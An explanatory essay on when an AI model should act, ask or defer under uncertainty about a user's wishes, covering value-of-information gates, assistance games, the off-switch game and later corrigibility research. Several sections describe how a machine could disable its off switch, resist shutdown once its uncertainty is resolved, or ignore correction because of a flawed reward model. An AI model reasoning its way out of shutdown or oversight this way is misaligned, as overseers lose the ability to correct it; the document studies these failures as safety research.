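An action gate could use any of three conditions. The certainty gate opens only when the assistant is sure of Ana's reward function R. The 95% gate opens when the assistant is at least 95% confident about the wish that matters for the task. The value-of-information gate opens when another question would no longer improve the choice enough to justify asking it.

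To compare them, suppose that the assistant can stack the papers neatly, discard them, or ask. Stacking pays 10 if Ana wants the papers kept and 2 if she doesn't. Discarding pays 10 if she wants them gone and −100 if she wanted them. Asking costs 1 and reveals the answer, after which the assistant does the right thing and earns 10. If p is the probability that she wants to keep them, the expected payoffs are:

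- stack: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p
- discard: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- ask: 10 − 1 = 9

An assistant behind the certainty gate would never act, because the Boltzmann model allows for slips and so no finite amount of behaviour can bring a probability to 1. Ana's answer about the papers would not help much, because it leaves the rest of her reward function unknown. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives the example of someone who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, in 2021 that the inference methods of the time could not track the uncertainty about objectives that truly advanced systems would need. Better methods would still not supply evidence about preferences a person has never had the chance to show. If leaving the desk alone is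 worth 0, the assistant gives up at least 2 every time, because stacking is never worth less than that.

Engineers have built versions of the 95% gate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes one for robots that plan with a language model. It relies on conformal prediction, a technique that uses practice cases with known answers to set a cut-off, so that the options that survive it include the right one at a chosen rate. The robot acts if one option survives and asks for help if several do. *Introspective Planning* (2024) uses the same technique, with a target of 85% in some of its experiments. The guarantee holds as long as new tasks resemble the practice ones, but it doesn't account for how serious an error is, so a shredded letter counts the same as a misplaced cup.

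Wrongly discarding the papers on Ana's desk is much worse than wrongly stacking them. Let p be the probability that she wants them kept. Asking is worth 9, so stacking is better than asking when 2 + 8p exceeds 9, which happens when p is above 0.875. Discarding is better than asking only when 10 − 110p exceeds 9, which requires p to be below about 0.009, or about 99.1% confidence that she wants the papers gone. A single threshold of 95% is therefore too strict for stacking and too lax for discarding.

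| Probability of "keep" | Stack | Discard | Ask | 95% gate | Value-of-information gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 9.76 | −96.7 | 9 | stack | stack |
| 0.90 | 9.2 | −89 | 9 | ask | stack |
| 0.50 | 6 | −45 | 9 | ask | ask |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 9 | discard | ask |
| 0.005 | 2.04 | 9.45 | 9 | discard | discard |

When Ana filed a single sheet in the earlier calculation, the probability of "keep" rose to 0.881. That is just high enough for the assistant to stack the rest under the value-of-information gate, but under the 95% gate it would have to wait for another sheet.

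The 95% threshold would be right for discarding if wrongly discarding a pile scored −10 instead of −100. Any fixed threshold implies an estimate of the stakes, which whoever picks the threshold may not realise they are making. The risk also grows with repetition. If the assistant discards twenty unrelated piles, each at exactly 95% confidence, the chance that it never destroys anything she wanted is about 36%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports simulations of a gate that rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a limit. With a limit of 10%, even a "cheating" gate that used the true probabilities often let the agent die.

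### Pricing a question

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea behind the value-of-information gate to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The value of a question is the expected payoff of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected payoff of the best action now. Leaving aside the burden of asking, this value is never negative for an assistant that reasons perfectly, because it can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway.

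For Ana's desk, the value of asking is 10 minus whichever is larger, 2 + 8p or 10 − 110p. This is 4 at p = 0.5 and peaks at about 7.5 when p is 0.068, where stacking and discarding are equally good. The assistant is then 93% sure that she wants the papers gone, yet a question is worth nearly twice as much as when it considers both possibilities equally likely. An assistant that asked only when it was unsure would fail to ask when the answer was most valuable.

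Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models apply the rule by estimating the probabilities themselves and simulating possible answers. In a guessing game, identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. An agent using the rule kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tuning was also unstable. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best threshold fell from 90% to 50% when the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.10 points.

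With a high penalty of 0.20 per question, the rule scored −0.96 in that game, while never asking would have scored 0. A perfect calculation would not do worse on average than never asking, so the model's estimates were probably inaccurate. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, although the stakes were higher in diagnosis.

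*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system, REVOIR, on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the current user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask good questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked. Extra answers should not hurt, so part of that advantage presumably comes from how REVOIR uses the answers it gets. Language models played the users in these tests, and real people may answer less helpfully.

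The desk example assumes that Ana's answer is always right. If her answers were right only 98% of the time and the assistant began at p = 0.5, there would still be a 2% chance that she wants the papers after she says "bin them". Discarding them at that point would be worth 7.8, while checking once more would be worth about 8.8 if errors in her two answers were independent. It can therefore be sensible to ask "Including the letters?" even when someone has just answered.

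### When waiting costs more than a mistake

The obvious objection to any gate is that waiting is also an action and can do harm. Suppose water is coming through the ceiling above the desk and Ana is hard to reach, so the delay raises the penalty for asking to 12. Asking is then worth 10 − 12 = −2. Stacking the papers somewhere dry is worth 6 at p = 0.5, even though the assistant has no idea whether she wants them. Under either the certainty gate or the 95% gate, the assistant would leave the papers to get wet.

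The value-of-information gate handles emergencies without a special rule. If asking a question carries a penalty of 4, stacking becomes worthwhile at p = 0.5, but discarding still requires more than 96% confidence. Above a penalty of about 7.5, no question is worth asking, and the assistant should discard only if it is at least 93% sure. Urgency therefore greatly reduces the confidence needed for the harmless action but only slightly for the irreversible one, which seems right.

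Horvitz discussed this problem in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, using LookOut, a system for scheduling meetings. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises Horvitz's approach, the system weighs acting against the disruption of interrupting, the value of a conversation and the option of delaying the decision. Later experiments found that notifications held until a natural break in someone's work can cause less frustration, so how much a question bothers someone depends partly on when the system asks it. More recent work also considers the drawbacks of staying silent. *PRISM* (2026) weighs the trust that an assistant loses by speaking up needlessly against the help it fails to give by keeping quiet. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lets the system stay silent, ask, offer a suggestion the user can reject, or act, and includes harm to the user's privacy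 among the drawbacks it weighs.

An assistant can also learn what someone wants by acting. Suppose Ana will see the stack and tell the assistant to bin the papers if she doesn't want them, that having to correct it lowers the value of the result by 1, and that the delay does no harm. Stacking first is then worth 10 if she wants the papers kept and 9 if she doesn't, an average of 9 + p, which beats asking at any p above zero. This doesn't work for the shredder, because shredding can't be undone. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers, while the other methods they compared needed more. In cases like Ana's stack, the requirement has the order wrong, because the assistant learns what she wants by doing something she can easily undo.

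### What the assistant can leave unknown

The payoffs in the desk example depend on whether Ana wants the papers, not on why she wants them. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 45% chance that she is keeping them for her taxes, a 45% chance that she is keeping them out of sentiment and a 10% chance that she wants them gone. A gate that required 95% confidence in one explanation would prevent the assistant from acting. But both reasons for keeping the papers favour stacking them, which is worth 9.2, more than asking.

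*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point about policies. If every policy that might be best visits some state equally often, knowing the reward for that state cannot help choose between them, so the machine need not ask about it. Some other methods score a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) does this, although it also aims to ask only when the answer should improve what the agent does next. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues replaced the value of information in REVOIR with a version of this score, its answers were about as accurate or slightly less so, and it asked noticeably more questions.

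The agents in the proofs by Plaut and colleagues need even less, since they learn only which action the mentor would take and never see the payoffs. An agent can therefore be almost as safe as its mentor without inferring a reward function. These proofs can be cited in favour of asking first, but they also count against the strict reading, that an AI must infer what people want before it acts.

But the value-of-information gate needs some knowledge of R. The −100 for a wrongly discarded pile reflects what Ana values, and the assistant has to get that figure from somewhere. If it believed the figure was −10, it would discard at 95% confidence, and the calculation would still look sound. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can keep making bad choices however long it watches. The gate relies on the same model, so it can't be expected to catch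 the omission.

### A rule that someone can check

This weakness is the best reason to want a check that does not depend entirely on the machine's own estimates. It is easier to check a log for whether an assistant asked before using the shredder than to tell whether it understood Ana. *Designing for Doubt* recommends that people decide by policy which actions count as high-impact and tie that decision to particular tools, rather than leave the model to guess from the wording of a request. Before such an action, the agent should describe exactly what it is about to change and get explicit approval.

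Current models can follow rules like this. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested three of them on cases in which a written policy determined whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. Models are much less dependable when they have to judge for themselves whether to ask. People don't find it easy either. Three students labelled 156 situations as calling for action, a request for permission, a request for a missing fact, or a refusal, and all three agreed on only 79.

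Tying the gate to tools also helps define what counts as an action. Liu and colleagues sort the tools in their test environments into those that look something up, those that verify something and those that change something. Only 176 of the 541 tools change something, so gating those leaves the agent free to gather evidence. The gate has to apply to every such step, because in 97 of the 263 pairs of tasks the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started work. For example, an agent that settled the traveller's intent perfectly at the outset could still cancel the flight before finding out that there was no window seat.

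A checkable rule can still be a bad one, since an assistant that asks before everything would pass any audit. Liu and colleagues guard against this by pairing each task in which the agent should stop with a nearly identical one in which it should go ahead, and giving credit only for getting both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

Written rules can also cover permission, which the value of information leaves out. Pochampally distinguishes asking for a missing fact from asking for permission, which may be needed even when every fact is known. An assistant might be 99.9% sure that Ana wants the papers gone, so by the payoffs above a question would waste her time. She may still think that throwing away her papers is her decision, and mind not being asked.

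## The case for acting while still uncertain

Under an action gate, a machine first finds out what someone wants and then helps. The main rival view, the continuing reading, treats these as a single process. Its best-known defenders are Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan, computer scientists who developed it together at the University of California, Berkeley. They propose giving a machine one fixed aim, to maximize the person's reward function, while leaving it uncertain what that function is.

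Hadfield-Menell explained on the AXRP podcast how this differs from copying people. A robot that watched someone's morning routine, inferred her reward function and adopted it would wash its own face and then try to drink coffee. A robot with the right aim would have her coffee ready by the time she finished washing.

A robot that only watches also misses most of what a person could teach it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if no robot were there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show someone else how to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be better to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare supplies are. The robot might also ask what a button does, or try making a cup under supervision, even if the first cup is bad.

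### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into mathematics as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the simplest kind of assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both players do
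- Θ, the possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one and only the human knows it
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀(s, θ), the probabilities of the starting state and of θ, which both players know
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

Both players try to maximise the same expected total:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, a^Hₜ, a^Rₜ; θ)]

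In Ana's case, the state describes where her papers are, and θ describes which ones she wants to keep. The assistant knows what kinds of wishes she might have and how likely each is, but not which of them she has.

Under this definition, the robot asks questions or acts cautiously only when doing so is part of the best strategy. Asking a question is one of the actions in A^R, so the robot asks when the answer is worth the interruption, just as it would under the value-of-information gate. Anyone who accepts that gate therefore already accepts much of this view, although in the full game the robot also considers what it can learn from its other actions.

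The robot has a similar reason to be cautious. While it is unsure about θ, it often does best to start with actions that are good under many values of θ, like washing Ana's coffee cup, and put off the rest.

Finding the best pair of strategies is hard, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs only the current state and its posterior over θ, not the whole history of the game. This makes the problem easier than it looks.

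### Teaching and reading between the lines

Because both players get the same reward, the human gains from teaching the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

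In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, not only when she likes them equally. A robot that takes her actions at face value will therefore misread her, so it has to account for her strategy.

This brings back the endless chain in which Ana and the assistant each model the other. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, found a way to close it. Their human is pedagogic, meaning that she takes into account what her actions will teach the robot. Their robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her actions on the assumption that she is doing this. She chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but the value of an action now depends on the robot's current beliefs b as well as on the state:

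P(a^H | θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

The robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a^H | θ) × b(θ)

The two equations depend on each other because the value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she values her actions. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, looking for values and interpretations that are consistent with each other. Large problems are still hard to solve this way, and there may be more than one consistent solution.

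The test was set in a simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, which has no spinach in it, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot assumes that she acts as though it already knew her recipe, and it fails to work out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot sees the same actions but reasons that if she had wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to make that clear, so she must want soup.

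With four recipes and no initial bias towards any of them, the two approaches cooked the right dish this often:

| Human's behaviour | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very erratic) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The humans in this test were simulations that followed the model exactly, so the table shows how much teaching could help if people teach the way the model assumes. A pragmatic robot can also read too much into what people do. If Ana stops sorting because the phone rings, the robot might take the pause as a message.

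The human and the robot also need to share a code. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a blue button and a red button that tell a robot which coloured object to fetch. Pressing blue for the red object works as long as both sides expect it. In a related problem, Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot can learn as well as possible from a person who acts purely to communicate, but that the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes her actions differently from how she encodes them.

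### The off-switch game

The safety argument for uncertainty comes from an even simpler game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

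Suppose the assistant is thinking of binning a pile of old magazines. This is worth 10 to Ana if she has finished with them and −10 if she hasn't, and the assistant puts the probability that she has finished at 0.6. Its options are worth:

- bin them now: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch off: 0
- wait for Ana, who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because Ana stops the assistant only when it is about to make a mistake. The assistant loses nothing when she stops it, since the mistake would be bad by the assistant's own standard too.

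If Ana misjudges proposals at a rate e, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. This is more than the 2 from acting as long as e is below 0.4. In general, if the probability p that binning the magazines is right is at least one half, waiting is better than acting when e is less than 1 − p. So the assistant should leave the decision to Ana if she is less likely to misjudge the proposal than the assistant is to be wrong in making it.

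| Probability that binning is right | Bin now | Wait, Ana never errs | Wait, Ana errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

An assistant that is 95% sure will go ahead without Ana even if she errs only 10% of the time. Higher stakes give it more reason to wait. If wrongly binning something is worth −100, as it was for the papers on her desk, the same assistant should wait unless Ana errs more than about 34% of the time.

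The argument depends on the assistant treating Ana's decision as evidence. A power cut can also switch it off, but power cuts don't happen more often when it is about to make a mistake, so it has no reason to leave itself exposed to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this precise for a robot whose belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is:

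Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

The first term is the gain from the human's knowledge. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′, which measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value to her rises. The second term is what her overrides would lose if they happened at random, and P(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. If her decisions have nothing to do with the value of the action, π′ is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. The car should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

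The last row of the table is a problem for the strict reading of the requirement, under which a machine must be certain of Ana's reward function before it does anything. A machine that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and if Ana ever makes mistakes, it calculates that it does better if she cannot stop it. It has lost the reason to accept correction that uncertainty gave it, even if it is certain of the wrong function.

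An assistant that knows what someone wants may still have a reason to defer to her. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a robot could know exactly what someone values but lack some fact that she knows. For example, the assistant might be right that Ana wants advertisements thrown away, but not know that her sister sends letters in old advertising envelopes. It would then have a reason to defer to Ana about the envelopes, though not about what she wants.

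Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. A machine that had no idea what Ana wanted would not know which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating that uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Extra uncertainty can therefore increase a machine's incentive to accept oversight while making it less useful.

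Later work has found that the basic result holds in some more complicated settings. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) adds an adversary and finds that the machine still defers in a range of cases, although it gets less useful information from a human it believes to be irrational. But if the human and the machine can each see things that the other can't, giving the human more information can unexpectedly make the machine less inclined to defer.

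### What happens when uncertainty runs out

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the action only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, use those sources, and then choose for itself.

We can see why with the same numbers. Suppose the assistant can find out for certain whether Ana has finished with the magazines, but doing so lowers the value of the result by k. Disabling the switch, finding out and then acting is worth 6 − k, while waiting for her is worth 6 − 10e. If she errs 10% of the time (e = 0.1), the assistant prefers to disable the switch whenever k is below 1.

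A shutdown also stops the machine from doing anything else. Suppose that whenever binning the magazines would be wrong, some other task is worth 8. If the machine stays on and learns the truth, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. If it lets a perfect judge switch it off whenever binning would be wrong, the expected value is only 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine now knows that blue paperclips were wrong. Letting people switch it off and pursue their own goals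 looks better than guessing between the other two, but the machine could also resist the shutdown, find out which of the two is right, and make as many as it can.

This would be fine if people wanted one of the two. The objection is about a machine whose list of possibilities leaves out what they want. For example, an assistant might assume that Ana wants her papers filed by date, by sender or by size, when she wants it to leave them alone. If she tries to switch it off while it is filing by date, it concludes that she must prefer one of the other two methods. After asking her which, it has no uncertainty left and no reason to stop filing.

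A sufficiently capable machine could also expect to resolve its uncertainty later, which would give it a reason to avoid being switched off now. Giving it uncertainty that no evidence could resolve wouldn't help much, because it would then act on the average of the possibilities, as a robot in an assistance game does when it can learn nothing more.

The Astral Codex Ten post complained that telling a machine to infer people's values just moves the problem up a level, because somebody must still write the right rule for inferring them. Russell replied that this is surely progress, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, but said that this does nothing to make a machine accept a shutdown.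 He argued that if the rule is perfect, people never need to switch the machine off, and if it is flawed, the machine pursues whatever the flawed rule has taught it. Russell also maintained that a machine that began with weak assumptions and gradually converged would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper.

Losing the incentive to defer seems harmless if the machine has converged on the truth, because it would then resist only mistaken shutdowns, like the toddler's. But the safety argument then depends on the machine's set of hypotheses including the truth, and on its having an accurate model of how people's behaviour relates to their wishes. If either condition fails, the machine stops deferring just when people most need it to, and they can't detect the error from how confident it is.

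### When the machine's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error can also remove a machine's incentive to defer while it is still uncertain. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

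The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, as it should be under the theory. But it now prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing a person tells it about θ can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which reduces the average result by 2.5. Nobody can get more than 2 from the game, so its expected value is negative however well the human plays.

Adding an off switch makes no difference. The robot calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0, so it ignores the instruction. The proofs by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey concludes that to accept correction reliably, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and its approximations would have to be free of serious bugs. Unless both conditions hold, Carey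 writes, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

Carey also considers programming the robot to obey any shutdown order. The human can then guarantee an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and then ordering a shutdown. But this works only if the robot cannot avoid situations in which the order takes effect, because a faulty robot that can avoid them will. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would otherwise have received leaves it so close to indifferent that a trivial advantage, such as reusing the parts of the shutdown button, can make it avoid the button.

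A sign error is the simplest case. Carey says that wrong priors can cause the same failure, and also describes a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same. If the robot checked its model by predicting what people do, its predictions would always appear correct, and it would then take the bad action. If shutting down were the action it failed to recognise, it could indefinitely ignore orders to shut down.

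These examples don't favour the strict reading, because a machine that had settled on the wrong reward function would ignore the switch too. They show that uncertainty about θ protects people only from mistakes that θ can represent. Carey proposes adding a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks this is feasible within the assistance-game framework, so the disagreement with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct, and had named wrong models as a subject for future work.

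It is not clear that anyone has since solved the problem. *Human Control* (2023) concluded that no existing algorithm gave a system an incentive to accept corrective instructions across a plausible range of toy examples. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists much the same conditions for the deference result: the machine must be properly calibrated, see human interventions as reasonably rational, and have no better way of getting the same information.

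*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the worry about missing hypotheses further. An assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function someone has, but not about whether she has one. If Ana's loyalty to her sister and her wish for a calm room are incommensurable, so that no common scale can compare them, then no θ is correct. More evidence might still make the machine increasingly confident in one.

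### A larger test in Minecraft

For years, researchers studied assistance games in small worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each of which can hold one of ten types of block, counting air as a type. Every block that either player correctly places or removes earns both of them a point, and every mistake loses them a point.

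Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that improves a policy by trial and error. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, the same inaction that a strict action gate would impose. One fix they tried was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. They point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Even the best version of PPO built only about 7% of the house.

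AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a system that plays chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network suggests moves and estimates how well the game is going, but it also predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The search uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves. In the same test as PPO, with a simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

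The assistant's performance depended heavily on which model of human behaviour it was trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared eight models of their behaviour. The models that chose actions based only on reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. Assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of the recorded players. This counts against relying on Boltzmann rationality alone, even for a task as simple as copying a plan in blocks.

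Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these better models as the simulated human and compared their assistant, AssistanceZero, with two others. One predicted the human's next action and took it when confident, much as autocomplete does for programmers. The other had further training in imitating an expert human assistant, similar to an early stage of chatbot training. Each of these two built less than 3% of the house and saved the human about five actions out of 245. AssistanceZero built 26% and saved about 65 actions. The researchers did not compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, because people would have had to judge isolated moves such as a step to the left.

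Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human, in random order. On average, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also showed several kinds of behaviour that the theory predicts. When a person outlined a foundation, it dug the foundation out, which requires little knowledge of the rest of the house. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

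This is good evidence that acting while uncertain can work better than imitation when there are far too many possible goals to list. The result also bears on another objection in the Astral Codex Ten post, that nobody knew how to build assistance games into systems trained by deep learning. Russell had replied that AI need not consist only of deep learning, and pointed to AlphaZero, which also uses old-fashioned search. AssistanceZero combines deep learning and search in the same way. But Yudkowsky answered Russell that such methods work for crisp goals in environments that the programmers fully understand, and building a house from ten kinds of block fits that description.

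Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to apply the approach to language models. The chat messages would be the actions, and the hidden θ would be a description of a task that takes more than a message or two to explain. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had done the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some of which the user cannot see. The assistant would have an incentive to ask questions and to look for bugs the user had missed. It would gain less from merely convincing the user that it had succeeded, because the reward would come from the tests.

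### People who don't know what they want

Participants in the Minecraft study could see a picture of the finished house. Assistance games in general assume that the human knows θ, which leaves out people who are still finding out what they like.

Hadfield-Menell and other Berkeley researchers studied this case with a gambling problem called a multi-armed bandit. A person repeatedly chooses between several options whose average rewards she doesn't know, and learns about each by trying it. The robot sees only her choices and has to help her. Her choices are evidence of what she currently believes about her preferences, so the robot has to track her uncertainty as well as its own. This made the problem much harder to solve, even for toy examples.

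One of the researchers on that project has since concluded that hardly anyone built on it, and that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, developers were instead using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has no human acting alongside the machine and doesn't explicitly represent people's uncertainty about what they prefer. It became standard largely because it was practical, so its success is only weak evidence that the uncertainty doesn't matter. AssistanceZero also suggests that some of the difficulty came from the algorithms available at the time.

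In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as mainly an analytical tool for finding where a way of communicating goals is likely to fail. He thought that building current systems as solutions to assistance games could reduce short-term risks, partly because the mathematics is based on the assumption that people will keep supervising and adjusting a system after its release. But he did not think this approach would meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe on its own.

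## The case for following instructions and norms instead

Like *The Specification Trap*, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether a person has a single correct reward function. It argues that estimating Ana's reward function is the wrong goal, and that an assistant should instead meet standards that suit its role, as people already expect of an accountant or a nurse.

The paper accepts reward functions for narrow tasks. Within a single task, people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another, so a set of numbers can represent what they want well enough. Ana, for example, may have a clear ranking of ways to clear a desk. The objection applies when a machine tries to extend that ranking to her whole life, as it must under the strict reading of the requirement.

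### A choice that no single scale can represent

The standard theory of rational choice assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that given any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people also have preferential gaps, where they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. In its example, someone has to choose between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

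A small addition to the example separates a gap from a tie. Suppose the person could also move on slightly better terms, with an extra £100 a year. She might then have these attitudes:

- no preference between staying and moving
- no preference between staying and moving with the extra £100
- a preference for moving with the extra £100 over moving without it

These attitudes are quite reasonable. She would like the £100, but it is far too little to settle a choice between freedom and security. Yet no function u that gives each option a number can represent her attitudes. Since she has no preference between staying and moving, u(stay) must equal u(move). For the same reason, u(stay) must equal u(move + £100). So u(move) equals u(move + £100), which contradicts her third attitude. If she had valued staying and moving equally, the extra £100 would have made her prefer moving.

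Giving each option two scores, one for freedom and one for security, solves the problem. Staying scores (8, 2), moving scores (2, 8), and moving with the extra money scores (2, 8.1). If she prefers one option to another exactly when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, she prefers moving with the extra money to moving without it, but has no preference between staying and either kind of move.

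A machine with a single scale has to combine the scores, for example by weighting freedom by w and security by 1 − w. If w is 0.5, staying and moving both score 5, and moving with an extra £100 a year scores 5.05, so the machine would recommend that she leave her country for that money.

Uncertainty about w doesn't help much. If the machine assigns equal probability to every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, the average is still 0.5, and it makes the same recommendation. It might ask her first, but she has no answer to give. If she chose differently on different days, a Boltzmann model would explain this as random error or a true weight near 0.5. The paper recommends representations that keep the values separate, such as rewards with several components, partly because they would bring a hard choice like this to her attention instead of settling it for her.

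Defenders of complete preferences often reply with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by her own standards. She starts with the offer that includes the extra £100. She swaps it for staying, since she has no preference between them, and then swaps staying for the offer without the £100, which leaves her £100 a year poorer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Thornley and by Petersen showing how to avoid the loss. She only has to refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the better offer, so she would refuse the worse one.

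The money pump argument concerns how people should choose, but an assistant has to deal with the preferences people have. The paper cites experiments in which participants did have incomplete preferences. It is less clear how often gaps in people's preferences matter to an assistant's work, because most errands don't involve choosing between values like freedom and security. An assistant that treated every hesitation as a deep conflict of values would be tiresome to use.

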